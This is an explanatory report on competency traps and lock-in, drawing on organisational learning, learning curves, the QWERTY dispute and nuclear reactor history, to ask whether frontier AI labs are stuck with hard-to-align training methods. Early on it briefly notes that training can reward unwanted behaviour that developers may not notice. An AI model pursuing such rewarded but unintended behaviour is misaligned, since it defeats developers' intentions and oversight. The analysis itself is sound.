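# Competency traps in frontier AI research: could laboratories be stuck with methods that are hard to align?

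## What a competency trap is, and the claim about frontier AI

An organisation is in a competency trap when it keeps using an inferior method because it has become good at using it. It has had so little practice with a better method that trying it gives poor results, and those results discourage the practice that would improve them. The term comes from research on organisational learning, which studies how firms, armies and public bodies change their routines in response to experience. Economists study a similar problem called lock-in, in which a technology stays in use because switching away from it would cost too much, regardless of its merits.

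The idea may apply to artificial intelligence. The few companies that train the most capable general AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are called frontier laboratories, and they share a method. Engineers start with a transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017 that suits long stretches of text. A neural network is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. The engineers train the network to predict the next fragment of text across vast amounts of writing, while an automatic procedure keeps adjusting the numbers to improve the predictions. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the procedure adjusts the numbers to favour whatever scored well. This report calls this combination the present method.

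No one writes down how the finished model should reason, which is largely why the fields of alignment and interpretability exist. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. It is hard under the present method because training rewards any behaviour that scores well, which can include behaviour that the developers did not want and may not notice. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network and how far people can understand it. If people could read a network's workings reliably, they could look for unwanted aims directly instead of inferring them from behaviour.

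### The claim in four premises

The worry is that the frontier laboratories have become so practised at the present method that they could not move to AI that is easier to understand or control, even if such AI existed. No standard paper makes this whole argument under the name of a competency trap. It has to be put together from several literatures, and it rests on four premises:

1. Practice makes the present method look better than rivals that nobody has tried at length.
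2. A rival that is easier to understand or control exists, or somebody could build one.
3. Buyers reward capability, so an advantage in being understood or controlled does not win the rival any customers.
4. Laboratories therefore do not switch.

The premise about practice comes from research on organisations in the 1980s and early 1990s that had nothing to do with AI. The premise that a more controllable rival is possible comes from AI researchers who are trying to build one. The argument depends heavily on this premise, because an organisation that keeps its old method when nothing better exists has made no mistake. The premise about buyers is ordinary economics, that people adopt a technology for what they get from it. The claim that laboratories do not switch is supposed to follow from the other premises, but one can also check it directly. Google DeepMind, for example, plans its safety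 research on the assumption that the present method will last. A laboratory that had dropped one successful method for another would be evidence against the claim.

The word "better" is ambiguous here. If the rival method would match the present one's capability after enough practice and would also be easier to control, a laboratory that passes it over is in a competency trap in the full sense, because it is losing by its own standards. If the rival would be easier to control but always somewhat less capable, a laboratory that passes it over has understood its own interests, but those interests conflict with everyone else's. More practice with the rival would not resolve that conflict, so the remedies would have to change what buyers or governments reward.

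The mechanism also operates regardless of which method is safer. If the next method turned out to be harder to align than the present one, the habits that keep laboratories from switching would benefit the public.

### Learning by doing

Levitt and March (1988) observed in *Organizational Learning* that an organisation learns which method to use while also getting better at the method it is using. In their example, a firm compares two software packages while its staff are growing skilled at one and staying clumsy with the other, so the results depend on both the packages and the staff's skill with each.

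This is usually harmless, because an organisation that practises its best method becomes a specialist in the right thing. In their definition, a competency trap occurs when good results with an inferior procedure lead an organisation to keep practising it, so that its experience of a superior one stays "inadequate to make it rewarding to use". This can happen without laziness or prejudice, since each decision to continue with the familiar method can be correct on the evidence available at the time.

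Levitt and March gave two conditions that weaken the trap. The old method is unlikely to keep its place if the new one has much more potential, and an organisation that learns the new method quickly gets through the awkward period sooner. They also warned that an organisation that quickly decides which method to favour is at greater risk, because it commits itself before the method that takes longer to show results has had a chance to do so.

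They also described a hazard they called superstitious learning. When an organisation would succeed whatever it did, because times are good or its targets are low, it credits its success to the routines it happens to follow. An organisation's success in a booming industry is therefore weak evidence that its methods are the best available.

Factory engineers had measured the effect of practice long before anyone wrote about traps. Research on aircraft production in the 1930s and during the Second World War found that the labour cost of an airframe fell as the number of airframes already built rose. Levitt and March give the relation as

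C_n = C_1 × n^(−a)

where C_1 is the cost of the first unit, C_n the cost of the nth, and a is a constant that stands for the speed of learning. It follows that every doubling of total output cuts the unit cost by the same percentage. The formula fits a large number of products, firms and countries reasonably well, although the learning rate varies a great deal among them.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the formula produces a trap. An organisation makes its first unit with method A at a cost of 100, and the cost falls by 20% with each doubling of output. After 1,024 units, which is ten doublings, the cost has fallen to 100 × 0.8^10, or about 10.7. Then method B appears, with a first-unit cost of 60 and the same learning rate. B is the better method, because it is 40% cheaper than A at any equal level of experience.

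The organisation cannot see that. B's first unit costs more than five times as much as A's next one. A cautious manager might order a pilot of ten units, but the tenth would still cost 28.6, more than two and a half times as much as a unit made with A. B becomes cheaper per unit only after about 260 units, allowing for the further improvement A would have made. By then the organisation has spent about 1,100 more than it would have spent on A, roughly the price of a hundred more units of A. It recovers that sum only about 1,000 units after the switch, nearly as many as it had made before switching.

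Changing one number at a time shows how much each of the two conditions matters. The first row of the table is the case just described. In the second row, B is learned faster, and in the third, B is much better from the start.

| Cost of B's first unit | Fall in B's cost per doubling | B cheaper per unit after | Switch pays for itself after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | about 260 units | about 1,000 units |
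| 60 | 30% | about 30 units | about 100 units |
| 20 | 20% | about 7 units | about 20 units |

A learning rate of 30% per doubling instead of 20% shrinks the whole problem by a factor of nearly ten. A threefold reduction in the starting cost shrinks it further. Such differences determine whether a switching cost (the money, time and performance lost while the new method catches up) is a minor obstacle or large enough to prevent the switch.

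If the organisation has already made N units with A, the unit costs cross after m units of B, where 60 × m^(−a) = 100 × (N + m)^(−a). Solving for m gives roughly N divided by 3.9, so B always needs about a quarter as much practice as A already has. The longer the organisation delays switching, the more practice B needs. If it had switched after only 64 units of A, it would have needed about 16 units of B.

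A refusal to switch is not proof of a trap. In this example, an organisation that expects to make only 500 more units should stay with A, because it would never recover the cost of switching. The example also assumes that nothing learned on A helps with B. Where people, tools or knowledge carry over, B starts partway down its own learning curve and the gap is smaller. How much carries over is an empirical question, and the answer will differ greatly between a keyboard and a computer program.

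### Why organisations stop looking

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, described the trap as part of a wider problem of how organisations divide their effort. Exploitation means refining known methods, and exploration means trying uncertain new ones. The two compete for the same money and staff, but an organisation needs some of each. An organisation that only explores pays for many experiments without becoming good at anything, while one that only exploits becomes very good at something second-rate.

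Returns from exploring new methods are less certain than those from refining the current one, arrive later, and often go to people far from those who made the decision. Because refinement gives quick, clear results, an organisation that adjusts its behaviour to results will drift towards it, even if exploration would bring greater returns over a decade. Each gain in skill at the current method also makes experimenting with another less attractive.

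March also simulated how beliefs settle inside an organisation. The model had fifty members and a shared official code, each with beliefs about thirty facts. Members gradually adopted the code's beliefs, while the code shifted towards the beliefs of members who were right more often than it was. Everyone eventually agreed, though not necessarily on the truth. The organisation ended with the most knowledge when members adopted the code slowly and the code changed quickly. Rapid conformity made individuals better informed at first, but it removed the dissent the organisation could have learned from. This is a toy model, not based on data from a real organisation, so it can show only that the effect is possible.

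*The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) describes three forms of this sort of short-sightedness. Organisations neglect the distant future and the larger system they belong to. They also neglect failures, because skilled people in a familiar field see few of them. One of the paper's examples is Ford, which cut the cost of the Model T for years and then found the change to the Model A so difficult that it had to close its factory for a considerable time.

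The neglect of the larger system matters for competing laboratories because when one organisation explores successfully, others copy the result. The benefit spreads, while the organisation that explored bears the cost and the risk. Each organisation therefore does best by waiting for another to go first. If all of them wait, the industry explores too little, even though no single firm has made a mistake from its shareholders' point of view.

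Levinthal and March also warned of the opposite danger. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones perform poorly until people have practised them. An organisation that reacts to each disappointment by trying something else can fall into a cycle of failure and change, never keeping a method long enough to learn how good it is. So a laboratory can have a good reason to be reluctant to abandon a working method, and it can be hard to tell from outside whether it is being sensible or is caught in a competency trap.

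Early bad luck can produce the same result as practice, even where skill does not improve. Suppose method A is known to succeed half the time, and method B is new. The decision-maker thinks there is a 55% chance that B is a good method, which succeeds 70% of the time, and a 45% chance that it is a bad one, which succeeds 30% of the time. B's expected success rate is 52%, slightly above A's, so the decision-maker tries it. If the first trial fails, the chance that B is good drops to about 34% and its expected success rate to about 44%, so the decision-maker goes back to A. Using A yields no information about B, so the decision-maker never revises the low estimate.

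Suppose B is the good method. A decision-maker who always picks whatever looks best at the moment will abandon it permanently with a probability of three in seven, or about 43%, including cases where the bad run follows a few successes. If B is bad but looks good, people keep using it and soon find out, so that mistake does not last. A more patient decision-maker would tolerate more failures, because each trial also provides information, but would still give up on the better method some of the time.

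In 1991 the economist Robin Cowan combined the two mechanisms in a model, which Liebowitz and Margolis summarise in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. Each trial of a technology raises its later payoff through experience and reduces uncertainty about its merits, but users can still settle on the worse technology. A planner who cared about all future users could avoid some of these errors by running more experiments at the beginning. Individual users have no reason to do so, since most of the knowledge would go to others.

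### When a whole market learns

So far the learner has been a single organisation. The economist Brian Arthur asked what happens when many separate buyers choose between technologies that improve with use, a property economists call increasing returns. In the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), buyers take turns, in random order, to replace a worn-out machine. Each picks technology A or B and keeps it. Half of the buyers prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology's payoff also rises with the number of people who have already adopted it.

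Suppose each buyer values their favourite technology at six points more than the other, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds one point to its value. While the two technologies are within six adoptions of each other, all buyers follow their own taste, and the lead fluctuates like a running tally of coin tosses. Once either technology is ahead by seven, even buyers who prefer the other do better with the leader, so everyone chooses it from then on. This takes 49 buyers on average, and the two technologies are equally likely to win. Under diminishing returns, where popularity makes a technology less rewarding, the two would continue to share the market.

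*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) concluded that an economy can become locked in to a technological path that is "not necessarily efficient" and not easy to change with ordinary taxes or subsidies. A small subsidy fails because it can't close the whole gap between a technology that has had thousands of adopters and one that has had none.

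A group can settle on the worse option even without chance. Liebowitz and Margolis reproduce an example of Arthur's in which all buyers are alike. The first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B, so he chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next. But B's payoff rises faster with adoption, and with enough adopters B would have been better for the group. The number needed is thirty if the payoffs are read as giving early adopters a share in later improvements, and fifty if they are not.

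Liebowitz and Margolis object that a real failure requires somebody who knows that B is better but cannot make money from that knowledge, a combination they think is rare. If every buyer knows how the payoffs will develop and expects a large market, all of them can choose B from the outset. If nobody knows, nobody can fairly call A a mistake. The owner of a technology can also sell it cheaply to early users and earn the money back from later ones. In their calculation for a market of a hundred adopters, the owner of B could afford to spend up to 2,090 on such inducements and the owner of A only 1,450, so the better technology should win.

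Arthur deliberately excluded this possibility from his 1983 model, in which nobody owns either technology and anyone may use it. A frontier laboratory looks more like the owner than like one of Arthur's isolated buyers, because it chooses repeatedly, pays for its own clumsy early attempts, and collects at least part of the later gain. Lock-in caused purely by a lack of coordination is therefore less likely inside one laboratory than in a market of separate buyers. This protection is weaker where rivals can copy a new method as soon as it works, and it doesn't extend to benefits the laboratory can't charge for.

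### The keyboard dispute

The dispute over whether real markets ever get stuck in this way has lasted forty years and has mostly been about typewriter keyboards. Levitt and March gave the standard keyboard as a familiar example of a competency trap.

They were drawing on a story that economists knew from the historian Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). In David's account, the inventor Christopher Sholes arrived at something close to the QWERTY layout while trying to stop the metal arms of his typewriter from jamming. The gunmaker Remington bought the manufacturing rights in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were perhaps 5,000 such machines in the United States, and rivals with other layouts were coming onto the market. Within about fifteen years the industry had settled on QWERTY, although newer machines no longer jammed in the old way and did not need it.

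David attributed this to touch typing, which its inventors had adapted to the Remington keyboard in the late 1880s, and to three features of the system that grew up around it. First, typists' skills had to match the layout of their machines. Second, the more typists learned QWERTY, the cheaper it became for offices to use it, which led more typists to learn it. Third, retraining typists was expensive, whereas makers could alter their machines at little cost, so they adapted the machines to the typists. David held that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system". As evidence, he cited a rival layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. According to US Navy experiments in the 1940s, its extra speed repaid the cost of retraining a typist within ten days of full-time work.

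Liebowitz and Margolis's *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. *Typing Errors* (1996), their version for general readers in Reason, criticizes the Navy's study of Dvorak's keyboard layout. The Navy retrained 14 typists on that layout and reported that their speed rose by 75% after 83 hours, from 32 words a minute to 56. A comparison group of 18 who got further training on QWERTY gained 28%. But the report does not explain how the comparison group was chosen, and the study measured the two groups differently. For the QWERTY typists it averaged several tests at the start and at the end, which alone cut their measured gain by almost half. Dvorak held the patent on the layout, and a later investigator, Earle Strong, reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

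Strong carried out his own test for the US government in the mid-1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the Dvorak layout as they had on QWERTY. He then gave them further training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Two smaller studies from the 1970s also found that switching took a lot of practice. After about a hundred hours on Dvorak, typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster than they had been before, and typists at Oregon State University had reached 97.6% of their old speed. QWERTY had faced competition before it became the standard. In the late 1880s, *The New York Times* reported many typing contests, and users of rival machines won some of them and claimed speed records.

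Strong's test was small, and it shows only what an office would lose by retraining people who can already type, not which keyboard a beginner should learn. Still, the studies taken together suggest that switching takes around a hundred hours of practice and brings a gain of a few per cent at most. By Levitt and March's reasoning, an old method can survive indefinitely when the alternative is only that much better, and little is lost when it does. The keyboard is a fair illustration of how habits and machines come to depend on each other, but weak evidence that an industry can throw away a large improvement.

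In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) held his position and accused his critics of circular reasoning. They infer that no better keyboard exists because some firm would have profited by adopting it, but this assumes that markets correct such errors, which is the point in dispute. He also asked why the burden of proof should fall only on those who suspect a loss, and not on those who believe that the present arrangement is close to the best possible. His logical objection seems fair. By the same reasoning, the fact that no laboratory has switched to a more controllable kind of AI doesn't show that none is worth switching to. It doesn't show that laboratories are trapped either, since somebody still has to show that the alternative is good.

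A newer study, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025), disputes the role of accident. It argues that QWERTY resulted from deliberate and creative design, and that earlier writers overlooked the competitive and patent strategies around it. This affects the story of how the layout began more than the question of whether a better one was later shut out.

Laboratory experiments have not settled whether people get stuck on inferior standards. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had people choose repeatedly between two competing platforms, and sometimes gave the inferior one a head start. In sixty runs the participants never got stuck on the inferior platform, according to the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). Heggedal and Helland (2012) repeated the experiment and got the same result. But when they raised some of the payoffs that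 players receive for failing to coordinate, the result no longer held, even though the superior platform was still just as superior. It seems that people can escape a bad standard, but whether they do depends on details that a theorist might have thought unimportant.

### Three degrees of path dependence

The sceptics' more lasting contribution was to separate claims that other writers had conflated. Path dependence means that early events shape later choices, and Liebowitz and Margolis divide it into three degrees.

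In the first degree, the starting point matters but leaves nobody worse off. Someone who began parting their hair on the left may do so for life. In the second degree, people chose sensibly on what they knew and later learned that another path would have been better. They may regret the choice, but they could not have known better when they made it. In the third degree, people did not take a better path, even though somebody could have recognised it and taken it at a net gain. The paper calls this kind of error remediable, and accepts only remediable lock-in as a clear failure.

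Liebowitz and Margolis's own test case was the contest between video recorder formats, in which popular accounts say the superior Betamax lost to VHS by bad luck. They found that the machines were nearly identical except for the size of the cassette. Sony had made Betamax cassettes as small as a paperback, and at first they held only an hour of recording. The makers of VHS chose a larger cassette that could hold a whole film. Betamax had been on sale for two years when VHS reached American shops, but VHS outsold it within months because buyers cared more about playing time than about a small cassette.

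Under this distinction, it is hard to show that frontier AI is in remediable lock-in. One must name an alternative that people have good reason to think better and a feasible way of getting to it. If nobody can yet say which other method would be easier to control, or whether it would work at scale, the laboratories are at worst in the second degree, and the sensible response is to fund more exploration. But the definition counts the total benefit to society, whoever receives it. A switch that would cost a laboratory money and spare the public a serious danger could therefore qualify, if some workable arrangement, such as a subsidy or a rule binding on all competitors, would bring it about for less than the benefit is worth.

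### Five questions for each case

The theory does not specify the important quantities, so we can find them only by studying cases. To do this, we can ask five questions, which apply equally well to reactors, programming languages and language models.

1. How much better was the alternative? An advantage that showed only in its supporters' own tests deserves the suspicion that the Navy study has earned.
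2. How fast could people learn it? This includes how much of their existing skill, equipment and software they could take with them.
3. Did buyers reward the trait at which it was better? Small cassettes were a real improvement that too few people wanted.
4. Where could it gain practice? A new method needs somewhere to be bad for a while, such as a specialised market, a patient government customer, or a separate unit inside a large firm with a budget of its own.
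5. What ended the hold, if anything did? Levinthal and March thought that an organisation could break out if its ambitions suddenly rose beyond what the old method could deliver, or if somebody persuaded it, even wrongly, that exploration was paying off.

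## Light-water nuclear reactors

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both cools the reactor and sustains its chain reaction. The name distinguishes them from reactors that use heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron. In the 1950s several rival designs looked about as promising, and some had safety advantages. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) argued that light water won because the US Navy had developed it early, for submarines. This history is closer to the worry about AI than the keyboard is, because the nuclear industry may have given up some safety, among other things.

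### How the designs differ

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, which split more atoms in a chain reaction. In most reactors, a material called the moderator slows the neutrons, because slow neutrons sustain the reaction better. A coolant carries the heat away to make steam, which drives a turbine.

Ordinary water both slows the neutrons and cools the reactor, but it also absorbs some of the neutrons. Light-water reactors therefore need uranium enriched from 0.7% to a few per cent uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Heavy water and graphite absorb fewer neutrons, so reactors that use them can run on natural uranium. Canada's CANDU reactors use heavy water, while Britain and France began with graphite reactors cooled by carbon dioxide.

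| Design | Coolant | Moderator | If the coolant escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | The same water | The chain reaction stops, but the fuel heats up fast |
| Heavy water (CANDU) | Heavy water in pressurised tubes | Heavy water in a separate tank | Power rises until a shutdown system acts; the tank can absorb some heat |
| Gas and graphite | Carbon dioxide or helium | Solid graphite | Heat spreads slowly into the graphite |

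The difference matters most when a pipe breaks. The fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive fragments of split atoms continue to decay. In a light-water reactor, the escaping water is also the main thing that could have absorbed this heat, so the fuel can melt unless emergency systems replace the water quickly. Graphite is solid, so it stays in place and warms slowly as it absorbs heat, which gives the operators more time to respond. In a CANDU reactor, the tank of moderator around the coolant tubes stays full when they leak, which also gives them more time.

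German engineers tested the gas-cooled design in the late 1980s on a small experimental reactor. They simulated a sudden loss of coolant with no emergency system to restore the flow, and the reactor came through safely, according to the National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992), a review by a committee of American experts.

Which reactor design is safest depends a good deal on the type of accident. Light water has an advantage when coolant is lost, because losing the water also removes the moderator and ends the chain reaction. In a CANDU, the moderator stays in place while some neutron-absorbing coolant drains away, so the power climbs at first. In the version the committee examined, it would climb by 50 to 100% per second until one of two independent shutdown systems activated. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 used a graphite moderator and ordinary water as coolant,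 a combination in which boiling sped up the reaction.

### How light water got ahead

Cowan reports that in 1955 engineers believed about 100 types of reactor were possible. By 1958 the number had fallen to about 12, although very few power reactors of any type had yet run.

The cost estimates of the time were too rough to justify this narrowing. Cowan cites a 1954 summary by Theodore Stern that estimated the cost of electricity from two kinds of light-water reactor at 6.4 and 6.8 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour. The estimate was 6.5 for a fast breeder, which can make more fuel than it uses, and 10.3 for a sodium-cooled graphite reactor. Stern added that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might lie within the margin of uncertainty. Expert opinion did not justify the narrowing either. In a 1957 debate in the trade journal *Nucleonics*, a Westinghouse executive defended the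 enriched fuel that his company's reactors needed, while a vice president of Atomic Energy of Canada defended natural uranium.

The US Navy had meanwhile chosen light-water reactors for other reasons. Hyman Rickover, the officer who ran its reactor programme, wanted a submarine engine that could work without air and fit inside a narrow hull, and a light-water reactor is compact. The navy also tried a sodium-cooled reactor in the submarine *Seawolf*, but it proved less reliable, as John Lindberg recounts in NEI Magazine. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. Westinghouse and General Electric had learned to build light-water reactors largely at the navy's expense.

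In Cowan's account, the first Soviet atomic bomb, in 1949, turned reactor development into a race. American officials wanted a working power reactor soon, and the navy's design was the closest to ready. The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency responsible for nuclear research, wanted to do more work before building a civilian plant but was overruled. The plant opened in 1957 at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. It used a modified naval reactor, and the Commission paid most of the cost, according to Invention and Technology's *Nuclear Power*.

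Utilities then ordered reactors faster than the industry could learn from operating them. Westinghouse and General Electric offered turnkey contracts, which fix the price in advance and make the builder pay for any overrun. In 1963 General Electric promised power from one such plant, Oyster Creek, at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60% below the figure the Commission had quoted a year earlier. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) describes the two firms' heavy losses on 14 turnkey plants. The low prices misled other utilities into ordering plants without a fixed-price guarantee. The average reactor ordered in 1968 was to have a capacity of 926 megawatts, when the largest light-water reactor that had operated for at least a year had a capacity of 200 megawatts.

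Europe followed the United States in adopting light-water reactors. American subsidies covered only reactor types already tested in the United States, which helped Westinghouse, General Electric and their European subsidiaries. European utilities took the rush of American orders as evidence that light water worked, and American utilities drew confidence from Europe's willingness to give up its own gas-graphite design. Each group treated the other's purchases as independent evidence, although the two influenced each other. France sold the last gas-graphite plant, to Spain, in 1967. Ten years later no manufacturer offered one, according to Irwin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian's book *Light Water*, as quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*.

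The sequence resembles Arthur's model, in which a small early lead lets one technology take over a whole market, but it fits a competency trap poorly because the buyers had hardly any results to go on. According to the Department of Energy study, utilities had ordered most of the plants they would ever build before the real costs of the earliest commercial plants were known. The navy's experience gave two firms a product to sell, and the firms' forecasts persuaded utilities to buy it.

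Construction experience seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Cowan cites a 1982 estimate by the economist Martin Zimmerman that completing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing a second cut it by another 4%. If that is right, a rival could have closed most of this gap by building two plants of its own, though paying for the first was the main difficulty.

Officials also eliminated some rival designs directly. Rofer (2015), in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, recalls that the reactor division of the Los Alamos laboratory, where she worked, suddenly closed in the late 1960s. She attributes the end of research on alternatives to Milton Shaw, who directed reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission. When one official stops the funding, increasing returns are less necessary to explain why a design disappeared.

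### Was light water worse?

This history is an example of a competency trap only if light water was inferior to the designs it beat. Cowan's main evidence that it was inferior was the load factor, the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce if it always ran at full power. Light-water reactors had averaged 63% up to 1987 and heavy-water reactors 73%, so a heavy-water plant generated on average about 16% more electricity than a light-water plant of the same size.

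Part of that difference comes from design, since operators can refuel a CANDU while it runs but have to shut down a light-water reactor to refuel it. Part of it probably comes from management. Cowan acknowledged in a note that his figures did not allow for differences in regulation. Light water looks much better in a comparison of national averages instead of individual reactors, mainly because of very good results in Belgium and Sweden, but it still trails heavy water.

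His cost comparison also showed heavy-water reactors to be cheaper, but the CANDU figures came from interested parties: a paper at a symposium on the CANDU and the records of Ontario Hydro, the utility that ran the reactors. For the lower of his two estimates, he assumed that a plant would run as well as Ontario Hydro's did.

The cost estimates that manufacturers gave the National Research Council committee favored light water instead. The CANDU's developer estimated 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 3.0 to 3.9 cents for three large light-water designs. The committee warned that the companies had used different cost models. It also noted that the Canadians had real costs to draw on because they had built very similar reactors, while some of their competitors had not. Experience may therefore have made the CANDU look worse by correcting its designers' optimism.

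Cowan admitted that he could not prove light water inferior. He defined the superior technology as whichever would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had been the one to survive. Nobody can observe how well heavy-water or gas-cooled reactors would have done with the money and the thousands of reactor-years of experience that went to light water.

Other writers have been less careful. The blog post *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) asserts that light water blocked alternatives that were "both safer and more economical". Park (2012) argues in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* that path dependence kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents.

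The National Research Council committee reviewed ten advanced designs and disagreed with this kind of claim. It judged that all ten could meet, or come close to, the same safety targets, and that manufacturers' claims of superior safety "cannot be substantiated" without detailed engineering and operating experience. On cost, it relied mainly on the utilities' research institute, which estimated that a large light-water plant would cost $1,300 per kilowatt to build and a gas-cooled or sodium-cooled one $1,725. The institute put the uncertainty at −30% to +80%, much wider than the gap between the two estimates. The committee was judging new designs that existed mostly on paper, so it did not refute Cowan's findings about older reactors in service. Still, nearly four decades after *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, specialists could not say which kind of reactor was safest.

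Gas-cooled reactors got some chance to prove themselves, with uneven results. In the United States, the 330-megawatt plant at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado closed because of cracks in its steam system and trouble with the machines that circulated the gas. A German prototype closed in 1989 after technical problems, as its owners faced higher costs and asked for more government help. Britain persisted longer. Its second generation of carbon-dioxide-cooled reactors began badly, and Dungeness B, started in 1965, did not supply electricity until 1983. But Cowan notes that from the mid-1980s these reactors were more reliable than other types.

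A utility choosing a reactor in 1975 would have had good grounds to reject the British design, but the same evidence would have looked quite different ten years later. Levitt and March's warning about methods that take longer to show results fits this case. Still, buyers may not have made an avoidable mistake, because nobody in the 1960s could have identified a better reactor with any confidence. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, the choice of light water looks like second-degree path dependence at worst.

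### How licensing rules favour the familiar design

Light water's position became harder to challenge once regulators had written rules around it. Early American regulators had no long record of accidents to learn from, so they imagined the worst accident that might realistically happen and required designers to prove that the public would still be safe. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of a history of American nuclear safety, explains that this scenario started from the need to keep the core covered with water. That concern is right for light-water reactors but doesn't apply to gas-cooled ones, whose cores aren't covered with water.

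The containment building shows how such a rule can raise the cost of another kind of reactor and might also make it less safe. Light-water plants have a strong shell around the reactor to hold in radioactive material if the core is damaged. The designers of one gas-cooled reactor wanted to leave out the shell because each grain of fuel has its own protective coating. The National Research Council committee was not convinced that this was safe enough. It also recognised that a conventional containment would make the reactor more expensive and might interfere with its main safety feature, the ability to cool itself in an emergency.

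The CANDU conflicted with a different rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, had always insisted that a loss of coolant must strongly reduce the reaction, but in a CANDU it increases the reaction. The committee expected that the developer would need substantial extra work to satisfy American regulators, even though earlier CANDUs had performed well.

Regulators know from decades of experience how light-water reactors fail, so it makes sense for them to demand more evidence about a design they have never seen in operation. But someone has to pay for that evidence. The committee thought the gas-cooled reactor would probably need a full-scale first plant, with federal support, before regulators could certify the design, and the reactor's backers put the development cost at about $1 billion. Large light-water reactors needed no such demonstration, because almost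 all existing regulations and regulatory experience concerned them.

The committee then recommended a low priority for federal spending on the gas-cooled reactor. Its reasons included the country's long experience with light-water reactors and the lack of commercial success with gas-cooled ones. Both were true, but if inexperience with a design is a reason not to pay for a first plant, nobody will ever gain experience with it. This part of the history most resembles a competency trap. In a note, the committee conceded that its plan "may lock the U.S. into LWR technology" for twenty years or more, though it still wanted research on competitors to continue. It gave the sodium-cooled reactor the highest long-term priority because it could breed fuel.

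Lindberg thinks the problem is worst in countries that have adopted the American approach, which he calls highly prescriptive and legalistic. A regulator could instead set a limit on the risk to the public and let designers choose how to meet it. That would be fairer to new designs, but it would require regulators to judge unfamiliar engineering for themselves.

### Why accidents did not open the market

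*Escaping Lock-in* (Cowan and Hulten, 1996), a study of electric cars, lists six ways out of a locked-in technology. Lindberg applies three of them to reactors: a crisis in the old technology, regulation, and niche markets. The other three are a technological breakthrough, a change in tastes, and new scientific results.

Two accidents in light-water reactors did not move the industry to another design, although such crises might be expected to help a rival. In 1979 part of the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and in 2011 three reactor cores melted at Fukushima in Japan. Lindberg argues that a loss of confidence in light-water reactors is more likely to end nuclear power altogether than to bring in a different reactor.

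An accident at a light-water reactor plausibly reduces orders for every kind of reactor, because few members of the public distinguish between coolants and utilities can burn gas or coal instead. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) argues that Three Mile Island both halted the growth of the American fleet and stifled innovation. The two effects are linked because the industry needs orders to gain practice with a new design. Similarly, a serious AI accident might reduce spending on all methods, including more controllable ones, instead of pushing laboratories towards them.

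Light-water manufacturers also adopted their rivals' best selling point, the ability of a reactor to cool itself in an emergency. By 1989 Westinghouse had designed the AP-600, in which water flows down from raised tanks to cool the core without pumps. Its backers estimated that it would need 60% fewer valves than a conventional plant of the same size, and 75% less piping in the nuclear part. Utilities that wanted this feature no longer had to choose another type of reactor.

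Regulation can also force an industry out of an old technology, for example by banning it or setting a standard it cannot meet, but in the nuclear industry the rules mostly helped keep the old technology in place. The remaining way out was a niche market, where a few customers badly want something that the standard product does poorly. Industrial heat was an obvious candidate for gas-cooled reactors. In the gas-cooled design that the committee examined, the coolant left the core at about 690°C, compared with about 320°C in a pressurised light-water reactor, and many industrial processes need the higher temperature. In 1992 the committee thought the extent of the American market for such heat was unclear, and it judged the ability to supply it "of little strategic significance" compared with breeding fuel.

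### New permits in 2026

On 9 November 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a permit to build four Xe-100 reactors at Dow's chemical site in Seadrift, Texas. It was the first American construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly sixty years, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). The plant will mainly produce industrial steam, and its owners need a separate operating licence before they can load fuel (Joule Post, *NRC Grants Xe-100 Construction Permit for 320 MW Dow Plant*, 2026). The project also has government backing (Department of Energy, *Dow, X-energy Receive Construction Permit for Advanced Nuclear Project in Texas*, 2026).

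The review began in the spring of 2025 and took 18 months. The regulator, the NRC, issued a permit for a small light-water reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee in September 2026, after a 14-month review (NRC, 2026). The comparison is rough because the sites and applications differ, but four extra months is a short delay for a type of reactor that the agency had not approved for construction since the 1960s. The greater burden of an unfamiliar design probably comes before the application, in testing the fuel and completing the engineering.

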